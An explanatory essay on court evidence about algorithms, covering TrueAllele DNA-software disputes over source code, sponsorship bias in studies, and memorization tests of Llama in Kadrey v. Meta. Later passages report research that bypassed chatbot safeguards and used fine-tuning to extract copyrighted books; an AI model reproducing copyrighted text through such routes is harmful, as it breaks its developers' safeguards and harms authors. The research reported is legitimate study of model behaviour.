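TrueAllele is a program that compares a suspect's DNA with a mixture of several people's DNA. Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, licenses it to crime laboratories and runs it on evidence that police send in. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, designed the program, wrote or co-wrote most of the peer-reviewed studies of its accuracy, and testifies about its results. PCAST wanted scientists with no connection to the developers to evaluate programs of this kind, but most American courts have not required this.

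### How the software weighs a mixture

Laboratories identify people by measuring short repeated sequences of DNA at about 20 places in the genome, called loci. A person usually has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. Blood from one person shows at most two alleles per locus, and an analyst can compare it with a suspect's by eye. But a swab from a gun may hold a few cells from each of three people. Their alleles overlap, the test misses some, and contamination can add others, so an analyst often can't tell which alleles came from which person.

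Probabilistic genotyping software tries many combinations of contributors and calculates how well each one explains the measurements. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this mixture if the suspect contributed to it, divided by the probability if an unrelated person did instead.

Suppose a swab has DNA from two people and shows alleles 10, 12 and 15 at one locus. One of them, the gun's owner, has 10 and 12, so the other must have left the 15. The suspect has 12 and 15. In the population, 10% of alleles at this locus are 10s, 20% are 12s and 10% are 15s.

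| Other contributor's alleles | Share of the population | Chance of the observed signal strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 15 | 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 4% | 0.8 |
| 10 and 15 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2% | 0.1 |
| 15 and 15 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0.1 |

A program that ignores signal strength treats all three possibilities alike. Seven percent of people could have left the 15, so the ratio is 1 / 0.07, or about 14. A program that uses signal strength gets 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.1), or about 23. The 0.8 and the 0.1s come from the programmer's model of how signals vary, and another reasonable model would give different numbers.

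The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so small differences at each locus compound. A ratio of 10 at each of 13 loci gives a combined ratio of 10 trillion. If a different model halved the ratio at every locus, the combined ratio would drop to about 1.2 billion.

A likelihood ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA. If 10,000 people were equally likely to have touched the gun, the odds for any one of them would start at 1 to 9,999. A ratio of 1,000 would raise those odds to about 1 to 10, a probability of only 9%.

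### Chubbs and Pickett

In 2012 California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old in 1977. One laboratory matched his DNA to sperm from the victim's body and calculated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would match, or about 100 people in a population of a million. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence.

TrueAllele uses more of the data than simpler methods do, so the gap doesn't prove that it was wrong. Cybergenetics later ran other methods on the Chubbs data and got ratios starting at 10,000. All of the results favored a match, but they varied enormously in strength. STRmix, a rival program, gave a ratio about 66 times lower than TrueAllele's, and two versions of another program, LikeLTD, differed by a factor of more than 1,600.

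Chubbs's lawyer asked for TrueAllele's source code. The trial judge ordered the prosecution to produce it and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused. The California Court of Appeal reversed both rulings in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*. It required Chubbs to show specifically why he needed a trade secret, and found that his expert had never explained how the code would help to test the result. The court also took his lawyer's understanding of TrueAllele's published method as a sign that she could manage without the code. Three years later, another California appeal court went further and refused a defendant both STRmix's code and the developer's internal validation studies, according to Justia's summary of *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018).

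New Jersey's Appellate Division reached the opposite result in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's expert look at the code under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The judges ordered access to the code and the records of testing and bugs, on reasonable terms and under a protective order.

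The two courts' rules were fairly similar, since Pickett also had to show a particular need for the code. The New Jersey judges considered whether expert testimony gave a rational basis for the request, how specific the request was, how a court could protect the company, and any other factors specific to the case. Pickett's advantage was his expert, Nathaniel Adams, who had already examined the code of two similar programs and could describe their faults.

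The judges also looked at who had tested TrueAllele. The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies by Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. Eighteen courts had refused to order disclosure of the code, a line of authority the New Jersey judges called a "house of cards". Many of those courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that cited two studies, both by Perlin, without mentioning his role.

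Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the court that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's evidence was newer than all the studies. Alder's March test has the same problem because it also predates the version at issue.

### What reviewers found in FST and STRmix

The programs Adams had examined included the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, which New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered the office to produce FST's code. Reviewers found that the program removed a locus from the calculation, without notifying users, whenever the frequencies of the alleles seen there added up to more than 0.97. They found no mention of this rule in FST's publications or validation materials, and they suspected that it had been added after a validation study.

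Almost anyone could have contributed to a mixture at such a locus, but the data at some of those loci could still have been slight evidence in a suspect's favor. The New Jersey judges accepted that the rule of dropping them made FST overstate the evidence of guilt. A tester could have exposed the rule by changing the data at one of these loci and noticing that the result stayed the same, but without the code, nobody had much reason to try that. The medical examiner's office later stopped using FST.

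STRmix is a weaker argument for reviewing source code. One coding error affected 60 criminal cases, and 24 of them needed new likelihood ratios. In *Pickett*, the court first described STRmix's errors as discovered after courts ordered access to the code, then acknowledged that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misstated facts about its software.

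Reading an AI model would help a court less than reading FST's code did, because a model's behavior depends on billions of numerical weights that no expert can check one by one. But the program that runs and scores an evaluation is ordinary code. If Alder's script skipped conversations of more than ten messages, or counted a crashed answer as safe, the 0.4% could mislead as FST did, and an expert could find the reason in an afternoon.

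### The case for testing without the code

Cybergenetics spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele and fears that rivals would copy it if the source code were disclosed. The company also argues that the way to establish a program's reliability is to run it on data, not to read its code. This is partly right, because even a perfect reading of the code would not produce an error rate.

Two federal appeals courts have largely agreed. Sutton (2021) wrote the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Gissantaner*, in which STRmix had linked a man to a gun with a ratio of 49 million. The trial judge had excluded the result, partly because she wanted peer-reviewed studies by people unconnected with the developers. Sutton reversed her. He reasoned that peer review provides its own independence because anonymous scientists check the work, and that every inventor has some self-interest.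 He also noted that private companies had produced many medical breakthroughs.

The facts made this an easier case than TrueAllele's. A New Zealand government agency had developed STRmix, and more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered it, at least two of them by outsiders. Gissantaner also didn't complain on appeal about his access to the code, so the decision doesn't settle whether a court should admit such evidence when the code is withheld. Sutton was also careful about what the ratio meant. The software attributed only eight or nine cells to Gissantaner, and they might have reached the gun through a handshake with his roommate.

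In March 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the use of a TrueAllele likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* and refused to order disclosure of the program's source code (Bove, 2026). The defense had received the algorithm, a log of changes and bug fixes, and a chance to run the program on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. One of its experts had reviewed TrueAllele's code in an earlier case but did not identify any specific error from that review. Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies published by then, and the court left that authorship to be raised on cross-examination.

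The best evidence in *Anderson* was a comparison with five unaffiliated programs, which all gave similar ratios. A bug in TrueAllele would be unlikely to turn up in all of the others. But Cybergenetics ran the comparison, and it can't reveal a mistaken assumption that all the programs share.

Testing also has a limit that neither opinion discusses, which is that a study can be too small to check very large ratios. If a program calculates its ratios correctly, no more than 1 in 1,000 people who did not contribute to a mixture should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, no more than 1 in a million should get a ratio of a million or higher, and so on. Researchers can use this to catch exaggeration. Sutton cited a study of 300,000 non-contributors, of whom STRmix correctly excluded 99.1%. A study that size can check ratios of 10,000, because at most 30 of the people in it should get a ratio that high.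 None should get a ratio of 49 million, and probably none would even if the program overstated such ratios tenfold.

The error rate Perlin estimated in *Anderson* also depends on the model it is supposed to support, because nobody could run enough tests to observe it. He estimated that a false match as strong as Anderson's would happen about once in 146 trillion comparisons. Researchers can measure a higher rate, such as the 0.005% of comparisons that produced false positives in a study he conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory.

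Outside scientists could check much more if they had the data. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. The final report still describes a lack of publicly available data for an "external and independent assessment" of this kind of software. Bove acknowledged this but held that federal law does not require such an assessment before the evidence is admitted. He may be right about the law, but a jury deciding how far to trust the figure of 11.5 trillion has good reason to care whether one has been done. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for the lack of data, because laboratories could publish the known contributors to their test mixtures and the ratios the program gave without revealing any code, although they would need to protect the donors' genetic privacy.

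### The privatization of proof

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code. Courts refused disclosure in 21 and granted it in three, including *Pickett*. In all three, the defense could point to errors that reviewers had found in comparable software.

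Courts that followed *Frye* or a similar rule refused in 16 of 17 cases, and courts that followed *Daubert* refused in three of four. Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule makes little difference. Four *Daubert* cases are too few to show that, and the count appears to omit the federal trial judge's refusal in *Anderson*. Still, courts refused in 19 of the 21 cases counted.

They use "privatization of proof" to mean that a private party controls the evidence and can demand that its opponent justify access, while holding the material needed for that justification. Chubbs had to explain what the code would reveal before he could see it, and Pickett could do so only because other courts had already opened other programs to inspection.

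A lawsuit over AI hiring software has the same circular problem. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools rejected him because of his race, age and disability. When his lawyers asked for the data Workday used to check one tool for bias, the company answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no evaluation data existed. Yet Workday's own fact sheet described statistical testing for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted the company's answer without inquiring further. They warn that such rulings reward companies for never testing their products.

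One proposed test for judges has three parts. The judge first compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, user logs, expertise and computing power. The request fails if the person making it can already prove her claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.

Next, the judge identifies the least access that would let her reproduce the elements of her legal claim, and uses it as a baseline. Her request passes if

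requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk.

The benefit is roughly what she would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. The developer may offer a substitute, such as supervised use of a secure computer, if it serves her purpose just as well and does not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

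For the customer suing Alder, the baseline might be permission to query the July version with the pharmacy's instructions in place. If that is worth $200,000 to her and exposes Alder to an expected loss of $20,000, the ratio of value to expected loss is 10. The test questions and scoring code might be worth $60,000 with an expected loss of $5,000, a ratio of 12, so she gets those too. The model's weights might be worth $5 million, but a 2% chance of a leak costing $500 million is an expected loss of $10 million. The ratio is 0.5, so that request fails.

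The baseline is the best part of the proposal. A request for the minimum always passes the comparison, so the developer can't refuse everything. But the first step still depends on whether the customer could prove her case with full access, which she may have no way of knowing. Replacement cost is also a poor measure of usefulness, since a model's weights would be very expensive to recreate and might be of no use to a jury. And Alder would supply most of the figures for its own risk. Judges would probably do better to use the test as a list of questions than as a calculation.

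### How much a sponsor's interest shifts results

Researchers have measured what happens when drug companies test their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported such results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies also reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

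The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. A court that examined only how carefully a company ran a study could therefore miss the problem. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a product to work.

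Selective publication can distort the evidence much more. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched journals for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies had to register these trials with the agency beforehand, so its files included those with disappointing results.

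| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The journals made it appear that 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' apparent effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them.

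These numbers give less reason to share Sutton's confidence that peer review corrects for self-interest, because reviewers see only the papers submitted to them. His comparison with medical breakthroughs also leaves out the regulator, which sees unpublished trials too.

The table also gives rough likelihood ratios for publication. Of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive, 37 appeared as positive articles, as did 11 of the 36 others. A positive article was therefore evidence that the FDA had judged the trial positive, but only by about 3 to 1. A trial's absence from the journals was evidence that the FDA had not, by about 23 to 1.

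Those exact ratios are for antidepressants and would not apply to DNA software or AI models. A judge considering Alder's 0.4% has no equivalent of the FDA's files, but could order Alder to list every medication test it ran on Alder 2, with the date, version and result of each. The list would expose no source code and cost Alder very little.

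## Kadrey v. Meta and the fifty-word test of Llama

Anyone can examine Llama, Meta's family of language models, without a court order because Meta lets the public download it, whereas defendants in the TrueAllele cases fought for years to see how that software worked. When thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books, each side hired an expert to test how much of the books it would repeat. The experts largely agreed that it would repeat about 50 words, which helped Meta win. A year later, researchers reported that one Llama model had memorized nearly a third of a book by one of the plaintiffs.

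Memorization means that a model's weights encode particular training text, and extraction means getting the model to output that text. A model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract, so an accurate test of extraction may reveal little about memorization.

### What the experts tested

The lead plaintiff was the novelist Richard Kadrey, and the comedian Sarah Silverman joined him. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books, many from shadow libraries, which are websites that give books away regardless of copyright. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

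Meta's expert, the computer scientist Lyle Ungar, used what Meta calls adversarial prompting, a method meant to make a model repeat its training data. The plaintiffs' lawyers described his work as "continuation experiments", so he probably gave the models text from a book and compared their output with the words that came next in the book. According to Chhabria, Ungar could not get any model to generate more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes. Many are only pieces of words, though Chhabria treated them as words and punctuation marks, and 50 tokens of English usually come to about 40 words.

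The plaintiffs' expert, Cristina Lopes, got the Llama model most prone to repetition to reproduce 50 tokens from their books in 60% of her tests. When Meta's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that she was not offering an opinion that Llama could reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

Chhabria describes Llama 1, 2 and 3 as products but does not say which versions the experts tested, which passages they chose or how many attempts they made. Without those details, the 60% is hard to interpret. The model had memorized an enormous amount if Lopes chose passages at random, but it may have memorized very little if she concentrated on a few that she already knew were easy for it to reproduce. Her concession points to the second explanation, as does her testimony, cited in Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), that only a few passages came out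 of any book.

Ungar's description also differs from the judge's. In testimony quoted in *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), he said he had found, on average, one passage of roughly 50 tokens per book that a model could reconstruct "with some statistical probability". That average does not imply a maximum of 50 tokens per book, because some books may have yielded several passages and others none.

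The 50-token limit may come from the test itself. Researchers usually ask a model for exactly 50 tokens and check only those. If Ungar and Lopes did the same, they could not have found a longer match, however much of the book the model had memorized.

Meta hired Ungar for the lawsuit, so his test was the kind of developer-run evaluation that Judge Kozinski distrusted. The best reason to accept it is that the opposing expert agreed. But two experts who use the same kind of test can miss the same things, just as the DNA programs in *Anderson* could share a mistaken assumption.

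Meta's staff had also looked into the problem. One internal message read "Llama is annoyingly good at quoting books", and a presentation described a "Memorization Measurement Engine". Meta responded that an employee who had seen Llama repeat training text put the rate at "extremely low", close to zero. The message contains no number, and the engine's results for each model and book would have been far more useful to a court than either remark.

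### What the judge used the result for

Meta did not deny copying the books but argued fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Meta had the burden of proof. Both sides asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant it only if the parties have no genuine dispute about the important facts. Lopes had not contradicted Ungar, so Chhabria saw no dispute about how much text Llama would repeat.

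He relied on the finding under three of the factors. The authors argued that Llama merely repackaged their books, and he answered that it would not produce more than 50 words of any of them. Meta had copied whole books, but he thought the amount mattered less when the models output so little. He considered the effect on the market the most important factor. He accepted that people might read Llama's output instead of buying the books if the model could generate significant portions of them, but he found that it could not.

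For comparison, Chhabria cited the Google Books case, in which an appeals court allowed a search tool that could show scattered snippets adding up to 16% of a book. Fifty tokens are less than 0.04% of a 100,000-word novel, which has about 130,000 tokens. But the two figures measure different things, because the 16% is what a determined user could collect through many searches, while the 50 tokens are the most that came out in the experts' tests, possibly because nobody asked for more. The equivalent figure for Llama would be the share of a book that someone could recover by trying every passage. Chhabria didn't have that figure. He had only Lopes's agreement that she was not claiming the share was significant.

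The authors would probably have needed more than a better extraction test to win. Chhabria thought their most promising argument was that AI-written books would flood the market and crowd out human authors, but they had offered almost no evidence for it. He limited his ruling to the thirteen plaintiffs and wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

The US Copyright Office overstated the finding in its summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, when it wrote that Llama "did not regurgitate any works". Chhabria had found that Llama would repeat short passages, but that they were too short to matter.

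### Greedy decoding and sampling

In the usual extraction test, a researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix. The test succeeds if the model continues with exactly the next 50, called the suffix.

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same text. Under sampling, it picks a token at random, weighted by probability, often from only the 40 most likely tokens. Chatbots usually sample, which is why they can answer the same question differently each time.

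The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the author's next token has a 40% probability and another token has 60%, but the rest of the suffix is certain once the author's token appears. Greedy decoding will never reproduce the passage, while sampling will do so in 40% of attempts. Now suppose that each of the author's 50 tokens is the most likely one, with a probability of 60%. Greedy decoding will reproduce the passage every time, but sampling will do so only about 8 times in a trillion.

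Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured the probability of the exact suffix. They multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model had produced all the earlier ones correctly:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if a model gives every token a 90% probability, *p* is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 had a *p* of 35.2%, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average to generate it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

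The researchers calculate *p* without generating any text. They run the passage through the model once, note the probability it gives to each of the author's actual tokens, and multiply those probabilities together. This lets them measure probabilities much too small to observe by prompting. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but often only the developer can do it with a closed model.

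### How many attempts it takes

As with Alder's clean tests, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of getting the passage at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a *p* of 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of success. To find how many attempts are needed for a 95% chance, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p* when *p* is small.

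| *p* for one attempt | Chance within 100 attempts | Chance within 100,000 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.2% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 7 |
| 0.5% | 39% | Almost 100% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | Almost 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% | About 300,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | Practically zero | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 3 × 10²¹ |

If a model has a 0.5% chance (*p*) of producing a passage from its prefix, an expert who samples once will miss the passage about 199 times out of 200. Even 100 failures in a row on one passage are consistent with a *p* of about 3%. At that rate, about 300 of 10,000 people who entered the same prefix would get the passage.

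The formula also counts a copy with one misplaced comma as a failure, although a near copy can infringe copyright. In later work, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that greedy decoding could often extract a nearly exact version of a passage whose *p* was around 0.1%. In those cases, a user would need only one attempt instead of thousands.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Meta had used Books3 to train Llama, and the datasets it downloaded, including Books3, contained all the books in which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs hold copyright. The sample contained some of the plaintiffs' books, as 404 Media reported.

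The researchers measured 100-token passages starting every ten characters throughout each book, so they did not have to guess which passages a model might know. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping passages.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a version with 70 billion parameters, had memorized almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers used it to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book, starting from the first few words of the first chapter.

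Meta's witnesses had not expected this result. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, testified that models generally could not repeat a novel or a chapter, and probably not even a paragraph, though they might know a famous quotation. Mark Lemley, one of the researchers, was also surprised. He told Understanding AI for *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* (2025) that he had expected a model to be able to replicate 1% or 2%.

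The 42% in that headline comes from the first version of the study. It is the share of the text that the model would reproduce, in 50-token passages, at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, the novel by lead plaintiff Kadrey, Understanding AI gave a figure of 0.13%. In a novel of 130,000 tokens, that would be about 170 tokens, or three or four passages. This fits Lopes's testimony well, so outside researchers came close to confirming the courtroom result for that book.

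A book's popularity seems to explain much of the variation. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used a model from the Llama 3 70B family to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from the book's first 500 tokens. They had less success with other books, and extraction rates rose with popularity. One co-author, Cristina V. Lopes, has the same name as the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' expert.

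This variation makes an average across plaintiffs a poor guide to any one of them. It also complicates class actions, because plaintiffs must show that their claims have enough in common, and a novelist whose book the model has barely memorized has a very different case from J. K. Rowling's.

### The July 2026 results

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) first asked whether the model had memorized a passage, and then whether anyone could realistically extract it. The earlier study had used one threshold to answer both questions.

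To answer the first question, they looked for passages to which the model gave a higher probability than it gave to comparable text it had not trained on. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. Even probabilities this small can be evidence that the model trained on a passage. A *p* of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens means an average probability of 38% for each of the author's tokens, and a model that had never seen the passage would rarely average that much over so many tokens.

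For the second question, they required near-certain success within a realistic number of queries. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt falls far short of that, because someone making a million attempts per second would need about 22 million years for an even chance of seeing it.

The model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries. The researchers found that it had memorized almost none of *Killer Instinct* and 31.3% of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates.

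Coates was one of the thirteen plaintiffs, all listed on the title page of an economist's report for the case (Spulber (2025), *Expert Report of Daniel F. Spulber*). If he holds the copyright in that book, Meta had it in its datasets, and Ungar's reference to an average "for each book" suggests that Ungar tested it. It is less clear whether either expert tested Llama 3.1 70B. That model belongs to the Llama 3 generation, which the case covered, and Meta had released it months before the experts testified in early 2025. But Chhabria gives no version numbers in his account of the tests, so his finding and the 31.3% may describe different models.

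The researchers have interests of their own. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, once represented Meta in *Kadrey* and has also represented Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright suits. He disclosed this in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) and added that he had no clients as of July 2026. He is also an author of the July 2026 paper, along with two researchers from Google's AI divisions. Google trains language models too, and authors have sued it over its training data.

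These ties seem unlikely to have influenced the main results, which contradicted much of what Meta had told the court. They deserve more attention when the researchers define terms, because a definition of "extractable" that requires near-certain success within a set number of queries will generally produce lower numbers, which help developers. Llama 3.1 70B is free to download, so readers can at least recalculate the result with a different limit, which nobody can do with the experts' tests described in Chhabria's opinion.

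### Did the courtroom test miss the memorization?

The courtroom test probably missed a great deal of what Llama's weights contain. The two experts looked for text in the model's output, where they could not have found passages with probabilities of 10⁻²¹. They could have calculated those probabilities, since the weights were available, but Chhabria does not mention that either of them did.

Meta's lawyers nevertheless told the court that "none of the original expression from any individual work remains in the model". The 50-token result could not support such a broad statement, and the *Harry Potter* result refutes it for Llama 3.1 70B. Chhabria did not need to decide the point, because the plaintiffs' remaining claims concerned the copies Meta made for training and whether it had distributed the books.

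Another court might have to decide whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A German court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026 that American courts had not yet faced the question. They predicted that judges would find a copy in a model only if users could extract the work easily, though they considered that result unsatisfying as policy. If they are right, the 12.3% for *The Da Vinci Code* matters more than the 68.5%, but the higher figure could become important if judges follow the German approach.

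Chhabria, however, was asking whether people would use Llama instead of buying the books. The courtroom test suited that question much better, because a passage that nobody will ever see can't replace a sale. Even many of the extractable passages are poor substitutes, since the user has to supply the preceding 50 tokens and therefore probably owns the book already. At $1 per million tokens, 100,000 queries of 100 tokens each would cost $10, about the price of a paperback, to get roughly 40 words.

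*Harry Potter* is different because a user with only the opening words could get the rest by using each extracted passage as the prompt for the next. *Sandman Slim*, with 0.13% memorized, could not be rebuilt this way. The Coates book is harder to judge because the 31.3% measures memorization, and most of what the model had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* was not extractable within the limit. But greedy decoding may produce a passage on the first attempt even when its probability under sampling is low.

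Meta gave its assistants further training not to repeat copyrighted text, which also affects what users can obtain. When the plaintiff Matthew Klam asked Llama for text from his book, it refused on copyright grounds. Ungar's test was meant to check those safeguards. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested base models, which only continue a text. Base models matter too, because Meta gives them away and any company can build a product on them. Someone who uses Meta's chatbot may get a very different amount of text from someone who downloads the weights, even though Meta calls both the same model.

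The experts' result was reasonable evidence that ordinary users could not read the plaintiffs' books through Llama. It was much weaker evidence about what a skilled user could extract from every version Meta had released, and almost no evidence that the models had not memorized the books.

### What a failed search can prove

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues draw no conclusion from a passage that falls below their threshold, because the model may still have memorized it in a way that a different prompt would reveal. Their calibration limits the test's rate of false positives but not its rate of false negatives.

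A court could have learned more from Ungar's failed search if he had also run his prompts on *Harry Potter* or another text the model was known to have memorized. If his method had recovered long passages from that book and almost nothing from the plaintiffs' books, that would have been strong evidence in Meta's favor. If it had recovered only 50 tokens of *Harry Potter* too, the limit would have come from his method. Chhabria mentions no such check.

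A better test would have calculated *p* for every passage in each plaintiff's book, on every version of Llama in the case, and reported the results book by book. Meta had the weights, the books and more than enough computing power. The plaintiffs had the weights and the books but not the computing power, though Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did the same work for 200 books at a university. When an exact measurement is available at a modest cost, a court should give less weight to a handful of unsuccessful prompts from either side.

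### What developers publish about memorization

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that developers that report memorization when they release a model generally use the standard greedy test. Developers give the model prefixes from its training data and count how many of the suffixes it reproduces exactly. The test takes little compute and is useful for comparing successive versions of a model, but it is poor evidence in a copyright case.

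Copyright law concerns particular works, while the published rate is an average over a sample of the training data. Suppose a developer samples equally from 1,000 books, and its model has memorized one of them completely and the rest not at all. The published rate would be 0.1%, which might reassure a judge but would be useless to the author of the memorized book. Greedy decoding also gives only a yes or no for each passage. If the model has a 40% chance of reproducing a passage but slightly prefers another word at the start, the passage scores zero. An exact-match rule also doesn't count a copy with one changed word.

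A low extraction rate for a base model also doesn't establish what a commercial chatbot will do. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* researchers could recover from four chatbots on sale in 2025, counting only long, nearly exact blocks. They recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards. After bypassing safeguards in the other two, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

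The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. *Harry Potter* is also about the easiest modern book to extract, and the developers have since replaced all four models. But all four had gone through the kind of further training that Chhabria credited with keeping Llama's output short, and the researchers still recovered most of a novel from three of them.

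## The fine-tuning study and the proof that copied text was memorized

The experts' test in *Kadrey* could have missed most of what Llama had memorized. A test can also report memorization that isn't there, which usually helps plaintiffs. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported that they had made three leading AI models reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. By September, people pursuing or planning copyright suits wanted to cite the study, and some asked Cooper, the lead researcher on the Llama memorization studies, what he thought of it. He answered in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the 85–90% figure came from an invalid measurement.

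### How the study got text out of the models

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. OpenAI and Google sell it as a service so customers can adapt a model to their own work. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries into prose, roughly what a commercial writing assistant does.

The researchers cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half as many words. They then trained the models to turn the summaries back into the original text. They tested the models with summaries of a book that was not among the fine-tuning examples, asking them for each excerpt 100 times. If a model produced long passages of that book, it must have learned them in its original training.

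For 30 of the 81 test books, the researchers fine-tuned the models on other work by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami. The models still reproduced long passages by these unrelated writers, the longest more than 460 words. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 words in a row when given the same kind of prompt.

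In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but machine-written stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues think the difference arose because the models had already trained on Woolf, and more training on familiar text reactivates what they memorized alongside it.

### Five words in a row

The 85–90% figure comes from a measure called book memorization coverage. A program compares each output with the whole book and finds every run of five or more words that appears in both. It removes any five-word stretch that was also in the prompt, and keeps what is left of the run if at least five words remain. Coverage is the share of the book's words that fall inside at least one of the runs it keeps.

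A book with 300 excerpts gives 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself. A phrase counts if it appears in even one output, and the program then marks every place it occurs in the book.

Average coverage was 48.5% for the models fine-tuned on Murakami and 35.2% for those fine-tuned on the test author's other books. Most of this coverage came from short matches. The table counts each covered word under the longest match that contains it.

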